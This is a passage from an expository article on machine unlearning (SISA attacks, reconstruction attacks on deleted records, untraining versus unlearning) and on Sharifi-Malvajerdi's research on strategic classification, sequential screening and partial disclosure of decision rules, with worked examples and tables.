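They also attacked SISA on three standard image datasets, this time letting the attacker see every shard's model. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about images they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the correct label. The attacker then deleted the images it had assigned to half of the shards. If the models were retrained from scratch, those for the targeted shards would be less accurate than the others in 50% of trials.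 The table gives 95% confidence intervals from 300 trials, first for ordinary SISA and then for the highest level of training noise tested.

| Dataset | Shards | Targeted models worse, no noise | Targeted models worse, with noise | Accuracy after deletion, no noise | Accuracy after deletion, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 89–95% | 49–60% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 95–99% | 49–61% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
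| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 82–90% | 48–59% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 98–100% | 50–61% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| MNIST | 6 | 85–92% | 49–61% | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| MNIST | 2 | 93–98% | 50–61% | 96.2% | 94.9% |

On MNIST with two shards, the attacker identified the right shard only 54% of the time, but the targeted models were still worse in well over 90% of trials. Adding noise lowered all six intervals enough to include 50%, but reduced accuracy by 1 to 6 points. There was far too little noise for the theorem to apply, so this is evidence of protection against this one attack only. The midpoint of every interval is still above 50%, so some of the effect may remain.

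### What retraining does not protect

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, argued that matching retraining is the wrong goal. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the records, and the data are either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, with sums of −1 and 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The first dataset becomes {2} and the second {−2}. An observer who knows this rule but sees only the final sum can tell whether the deleted records included −1 or 1. The update matches retraining exactly, so the leak comes from the other people's decisions. Chourasia and Shah proved that an algorithm can satisfy even a stricter version of the adaptive definition and still leak in this way.

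Chourasia and Shah's other objection concerns secret stored models. They constructed an algorithm that meets the usual definition of unlearning at every release but reveals a little about a deleted record each time, until an observer can identify it. The definition of imperfect unlearning in Descent-to-Delete does not rule out such leaks, though this example does not show that Descent-to-Delete itself leaks. Their own method also continues gradient descent from the current model, but it adds noise at every step, stores nothing secret and keeps the remaining records differentially private. They showed that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary when requests are adaptive.

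An observer who sees the model both before and after a deletion can learn much more. If the average salary of ten employees is $50,000, and the average of the other nine after one leaves is $49,000, the one who left earned $59,000. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extended this idea to entire records. Kearns and Roth were among the co-authors. For linear regression with parameters β⁺ before the deletion and β⁻ after it,

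C(β⁺ − β⁻) = a · x,

where x holds the deleted person's features, a is a single number and C is a matrix that describes how the features vary together. The attacker estimates C from public data on similar people. The model's constant term acts as a feature that always equals 1, which gives the scale and therefore x.

On census data from New York, California and Texas, the attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly, even though the team had retrained each model in full. Before any deletion, a leading attack did barely better than chance at telling whether someone was in the training data. A deletion request can therefore expose a person whom the original model had protected fairly well, if the attacker has the model's parameters from before and after the deletion.

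Bertran and colleagues recommended differential privacy as a defense. Descent-to-Delete already had some of this protection, because the models it publishes before and after a deletion together satisfy differential privacy with parameters 2ε and 2δ. Chourasia and Shah left comparisons between the two models out of their analysis, reasoning that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request.

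### Deep networks and language models

Some guarantees extend to deep networks. SISA gives exact deletion for requests fixed in advance, and Gupta and colleagues cover adaptive requests in theory. Chourasia and Shah have a guarantee for non-convex losses that are smooth and bounded. The standard classification loss is unbounded, so a designer would have to cap it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a model trained with differential privacy needs no update for a single deletion. But the bound on ε grows in proportion to the number of deleted records. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 10 for a hundred, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000.

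Researchers have mostly favored approximate methods, which need less computation and preserve accuracy better. They usually evaluate these methods with tests instead of proofs, and the tests can be misleading. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) used eight such methods to remove 20% of the training images from an image classifier, then reused each network's internal features to classify flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% accuracy, while the eight methods ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. The original network, with nothing removed, also scored 89.7%, so a high score here does not show that a method has removed anything.

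They also proved that removing even a tiny fraction of the data and retraining can lead a model to learn a feature it previously lacked. An unlearning method that only erases information cannot reproduce this.

Developers of language models often use "unlearning" in a different sense, to mean removing things such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or a tendency to produce toxic text. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the older goal, including the definition in Descent-to-Delete, "untraining". Suppose a model was trained on 1,000 articles about a dangerous virus and a developer supplies 50 of them as examples. Untraining should match a model trained on everything except those 50, which could still provide a great deal of information about the virus, while unlearning, in their sense, should match a model trained on none of the 1,000.

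That second standard is much harder to apply. The developer usually cannot list every relevant document, and researchers who start from someone else's pretrained model often don't know what was in its training data, or even whether it included the examples they want the model to forget. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore only sketch a definition, and leave open how to measure whether a model meets it.

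## Research in Chicago on people who adapt to a classifier

In Chicago, Sharifi-Malvajerdi studied people who change their data to get a better result from a classifier. The work on adaptive deletion requests instead dealt with people who withdraw their data in response to a published model.

### Three years at TTIC

TTIC's *Research Assistant Professor Alumni* lists Sharifi-Malvajerdi at the institute from 2022 to 2025. TTIC's *What is a research assistant professor* describes the position as a three-year research post off the tenure track. The institute pays the salary, and holders choose their own research, can apply for grants and co-advise students, and do not have to teach. Many go on to permanent jobs in universities or industry. The alumni list, the latest record of where he works, places him on the machine learning research team at the bank Morgan Stanley as of 2025.

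While at TTIC, he helped organize TOC4Fairness (Theory of Computing for Fairness), a weekly seminar series. The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness uses the same name for its website. The collaboration aims to give the field firm mathematical foundations, according to the Simons Foundation's *2025 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. The rest of Sharifi-Malvajerdi's public record is research.

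As of April 2024, Sharifi-Malvajerdi listed two papers from his time in Chicago. He wrote both with Lee Cohen, Kevin Stangl and Ali Vakilian, who were at TTIC when the first appeared, and with Juba Ziani.

### Who moves to meet a threshold

Both papers are about strategic classification, which means learning a classifier when the people classified can change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who introduced equalized odds, proposed the standard model with three colleagues in 2016. The designer commits to a classifier h, and each person then responds. As Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, write it, a person with features u switches to the features v that maximize

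Value(h(v)) − Cost(u, v),

where the value is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

Suppose a lender scores its applicants, and those with a true score of 70 or more would repay. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy, for example by opening extra credit cards. Each point costs them a tenth of what the loan is worth, so nobody will pay for more than ten points. If the cutoff is 70, everyone between 60 and 70 moves up to 70, and the lender approves them all by mistake. If the cutoff is 80, applicants between 70 and 80 move up to 80, and those below 70 don't move because it would cost more than the loan is worth. The lender then makes no mistakes, but qualified applicants with true scores below 80 have to pay to be approved.

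### Tests taken one after another

Employers, universities and lenders often use several tests in a row, and an applicant who has passed one no longer has to meet its requirement. In *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023), Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues showed that this can make the tests easier to game. In their model, a person is qualified only if their original features pass every test. Each test is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the features must reach a cutoff, and the effort of gaming is the total distance the person moves their features.

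Their example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and an applicant who starts at zero on both. The first test counts x₁ against the applicant, but the second requires it. This could happen if a lender first checked for low debt and then for a history of borrowing.

| Position | (x₁, x₂) | First test: 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1 | Second test: x₁ ≥ 1 | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | fails | fails | 0 |
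| Moved for the first test | (0, 0.25) | passes | fails | 0.25 |
| Moved again for the second test | (1, 0.25) | fails | passes | 1.25 |
| Alternative: one move to pass both | (1, 1) | passes | passes | 1.41 |

By the second test, the applicant would fail the first one, but nobody checks it again. Cohen and colleagues call this zig-zagging. They also give a formula for the cheapest zig-zag with two features and two tests:

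d · cos θ + p · sin θ.

Here d is the distance from the start to the boundary of the first test (0.2), p is the distance along that boundary from the point nearest the start to where the two boundaries meet (1.4), and θ is the angle of the region that passes both tests (about 53°). This gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.24, slightly less than the path in the table.

There is no limit to how large the saving can be. If the tests are x₁/30 + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁/30 − x₂ ≥ 1, an applicant who starts at zero has to move 30 units to pass both at once. To pass them in order, the applicant can move to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1), a total of 3 units. Zig-zagging saves nothing with two tests if θ is 90° or more, or with any number of tests if raising a feature never hurts an applicant on any of them.

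To defend against gaming, a firm would ideally find the most accurate set of tests given how people will respond. That is computationally hard even for a single classifier, so Cohen and colleagues chose the narrower goal of accepting as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. If everyone can move up to a total distance τ, the best linear defense is to shift the boundary of every test by τ. An unqualified person fails at least one of the original tests, so a move of length τ cannot reach that test's new boundary.

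This defense rejects some qualified people. With τ = 1.25, the tests in the table become 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 7.25 and x₁ ≥ 2.25. An applicant at (1, 1) is barely qualified and would now have to move 2.75 units, so the firm rejects them. An applicant at (1.1, 2.7) passes the first test without moving and needs 1.15 units for the second, which is within the distance they can move. If they had to pass both tests at once, they would need 1.40 units and would fail. With the defense, testing in sequence therefore accepts more qualified people than testing all at once, and still accepts no unqualified ones.

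Qualified people with budgets below τ may be rejected too. Cohen and colleagues give an example of two groups who start from the same features but have budgets of 1.25 and 1.41 units. They write that only the second group could zig-zag from (0, 0), but this seems to be a mistake, since the zig-zag in their own example takes 1.25 units. From that starting point, the group with the smaller budget is unable to pass only if the firm gives both tests at once.

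### Revealing part of the rule

The first paper assumes that applicants know the tests exactly, but credit scoring companies keep their formulas secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that people share a prior belief π, which gives a probability for each classifier that might be in use. The owner has already chosen a classifier and can announce a set H of classifiers that includes it. For example, an employer might name the topics of an interview, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. People rule out everything outside H and divide the remaining probabilities by π(H), so that they add up to 1. They then choose the features that maximize their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

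One of the paper's examples, with its units changed, fits the lender above. Half the applicants have a true score of 67 and half have 71, so only those with 71 are qualified. The cutoff is 72, but applicants think there is a 20% chance it is 68, a 10% chance it is 72 and a 70% chance it is 74.

| What the lender announces | Applicants at 67 (unqualified) | Applicants at 71 (qualified) | Accuracy |
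|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 72 | move to 72, accepted | move to 72, accepted | 50% |
| Nothing | move to 74, accepted | move to 74, accepted | 50% |
| The cutoff is 68 or 72 | move to 68, rejected | move to 72, accepted | 100% |

After the third announcement, applicants think the cutoff is 68 with probability two thirds. For someone at 67, moving to 68 is worth 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57, while moving to 72 is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so they stop at 68. Someone at 71 already clears 68, and one more point raises their chance of passing from two thirds to 1. The announcement is true, but it works by getting unqualified applicants to work toward a cutoff that the lender knows is wrong.

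In this example, the lender could also get every decision right by openly setting the cutoff at 80, so partial disclosure matters most when the owner cannot raise the cutoff that far. In another of the paper's examples, where scores have a maximum, the best cutoff the owner can announce gives 55% accuracy. Keeping that cutoff secret raises accuracy to 100%, because people believe it is probably lower and the unqualified ones aim too low.

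The paper gives an exact rule for the case where people think every cutoff in some range is equally likely. In the lending example, nobody moves if the announced range is at least ten points wide. If it is narrower, everyone less than ten points below the top of the range moves to the top. The lender therefore wants the top to be as close as possible to 80. Suppose the cutoff is 75 and people believe it is somewhere between 74 and 82. Announcing "between 74 and 80" makes every decision correct. Announcing 75 lets in unqualified applicants between 65 and 70, and announcing nothing shuts out qualified ones between 70 and 72.

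The best policy also depends on which mistakes matter. For this kind of single-score test, Cohen and colleagues proved that full disclosure always minimizes wrongful rejections. For wrongful acceptances, disclosing nothing is at least as good as full disclosure, though partial disclosure can be better than either.

Some of these problems are hard to compute. With n possible classifiers, an applicant could check all 2ⁿ subsets and work out how to pass every classifier in each one with the least effort. If the classifiers can have any shape, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even with two features and a subroutine that finds the point requiring the least effort for any subset. Linear classifiers are much easier when there are few features. Twenty of them divide a two-feature space into at most 211 regions, so an applicant can check one point in each region instead of about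 a million subsets. A fast approximate method also works when each additional test takes less effort the more tests a person has already prepared for. The hard cases weaken the assumption that people respond optimally.

The owner's problem is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even when each person has only a single score, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof relies on the owner's ability to add very high cutoffs to the announced set, which makes people less confident in the true one. Reaching exactly the right level of confidence requires choosing cutoffs whose probabilities add up to a target, which is a well-known hard problem. If the possible cutoffs are all equally likely, an algorithm finds the best announcement in time proportional to n³.

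### Unequal effects on groups

The 2024 paper left open how partial disclosure affects groups with different costs or beliefs. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) took up this question in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*. They replaced the yes-or-no decision with a score that is a weighted sum of features. People see the weights with random noise added, and the designer chooses how much noise to add.

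Suppose a classifier uses one feature with a weight of 1, and changing that feature by Δ costs ½aΔ², where a is 1 for the advantaged group and 2 for the other. If everyone knows the weight, the groups raise the feature by 1 and 0.5, and their benefits after costs are 0.5 and 0.25. If people instead see the weight with added noise of standard deviation σ and treat what they see as correct, the average score gains are still 1 and 0.5, but the average benefits after costs become (1 − σ²)/2 and (1 − σ²)/4. When σ is 2, the groups lose an average of 1.5 and 0.75. The advantaged group loses more because its lower costs lead it to make larger changes in response to bad information.

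People who combine the noisy signal with a prior belief overreact less, so the gap between the groups stays bounded. The gap is often smallest at an intermediate level of noise. In the same example, if the prior is centered on the true weight and has a standard deviation of 1, the gap in benefits is 0.25 with either full information or no information, and about 0.19 when σ is 1.

But the gap narrows only because both groups lose a quarter of their benefit. The same happens whenever one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, since their benefits then rise and fall in proportion. Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that when people take the signal at face value, both groups do best with full information, so withholding it to narrow the gap leaves both worse off.

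The groups may also start with different knowledge of the rule. If the disadvantaged group knows only some of the features that the advantaged group knows, revealing more can narrow the gap in scores. If the advantaged group knows less, revealing more can widen the gap, because that group can act on the new information more easily. The paper does not examine how disclosure affects the accuracy of the scores.

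### Real improvement and uncertain costs

Both of Sharifi-Malvajerdi's papers assume that changing one's features never makes one better qualified. This is reasonable for opening extra credit cards, but less so for studying for an exam or preparing for an interview, which the papers also use as examples. Ahmadi and colleagues cite several studies that drop the assumption and look for rules that encourage real improvement. If the applicants between 60 and 70 in the lending example became creditworthy by reaching 70, a cutoff of 70 would misclassify no one, and a cutoff of 80 would require needless effort. Zig-zagging would still be a problem, because the applicant who ends at (1, 0.25) fails the first test even if every change was real.

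The defense against zig-zagging also requires the firm to know how far people can move. If they can move 2 units and the firm shifts its tests by only 1.25, some unqualified people will pass. If they can move only 0.5 units, the same shift will make the firm reject qualified people it could safely have accepted.

Ahmadi and colleagues require less exact knowledge of how people can change their features. Their designer has a list of which sets of features people can switch between, and one of their guarantees holds even if the list includes switches nobody can make. They also need no sample of unmanipulated data, because applicants arrive one at a time and the designer updates the classifier as they do.

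A standard method for this setting takes a majority vote among the classifiers that have made no mistakes so far. With 1,000 candidates, one of them perfect, it makes fewer than ten mistakes on people who do not adapt, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. If people do adapt, it can be wrong about every applicant. Ahmadi and colleagues give a replacement whose number of mistakes is at most proportional to Δ · ln(number of candidates), where Δ is the largest number of alternatives that one person can switch to. They also prove that every method that does not use randomness makes at least Δ − 1 mistakes in the worst case.

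A designer who picks a classifier at random can achieve higher accuracy by showing applicants which one was drawn before they respond, rather than only the probabilities. In the Bayesian model, by contrast, hiding part of the rule can help.
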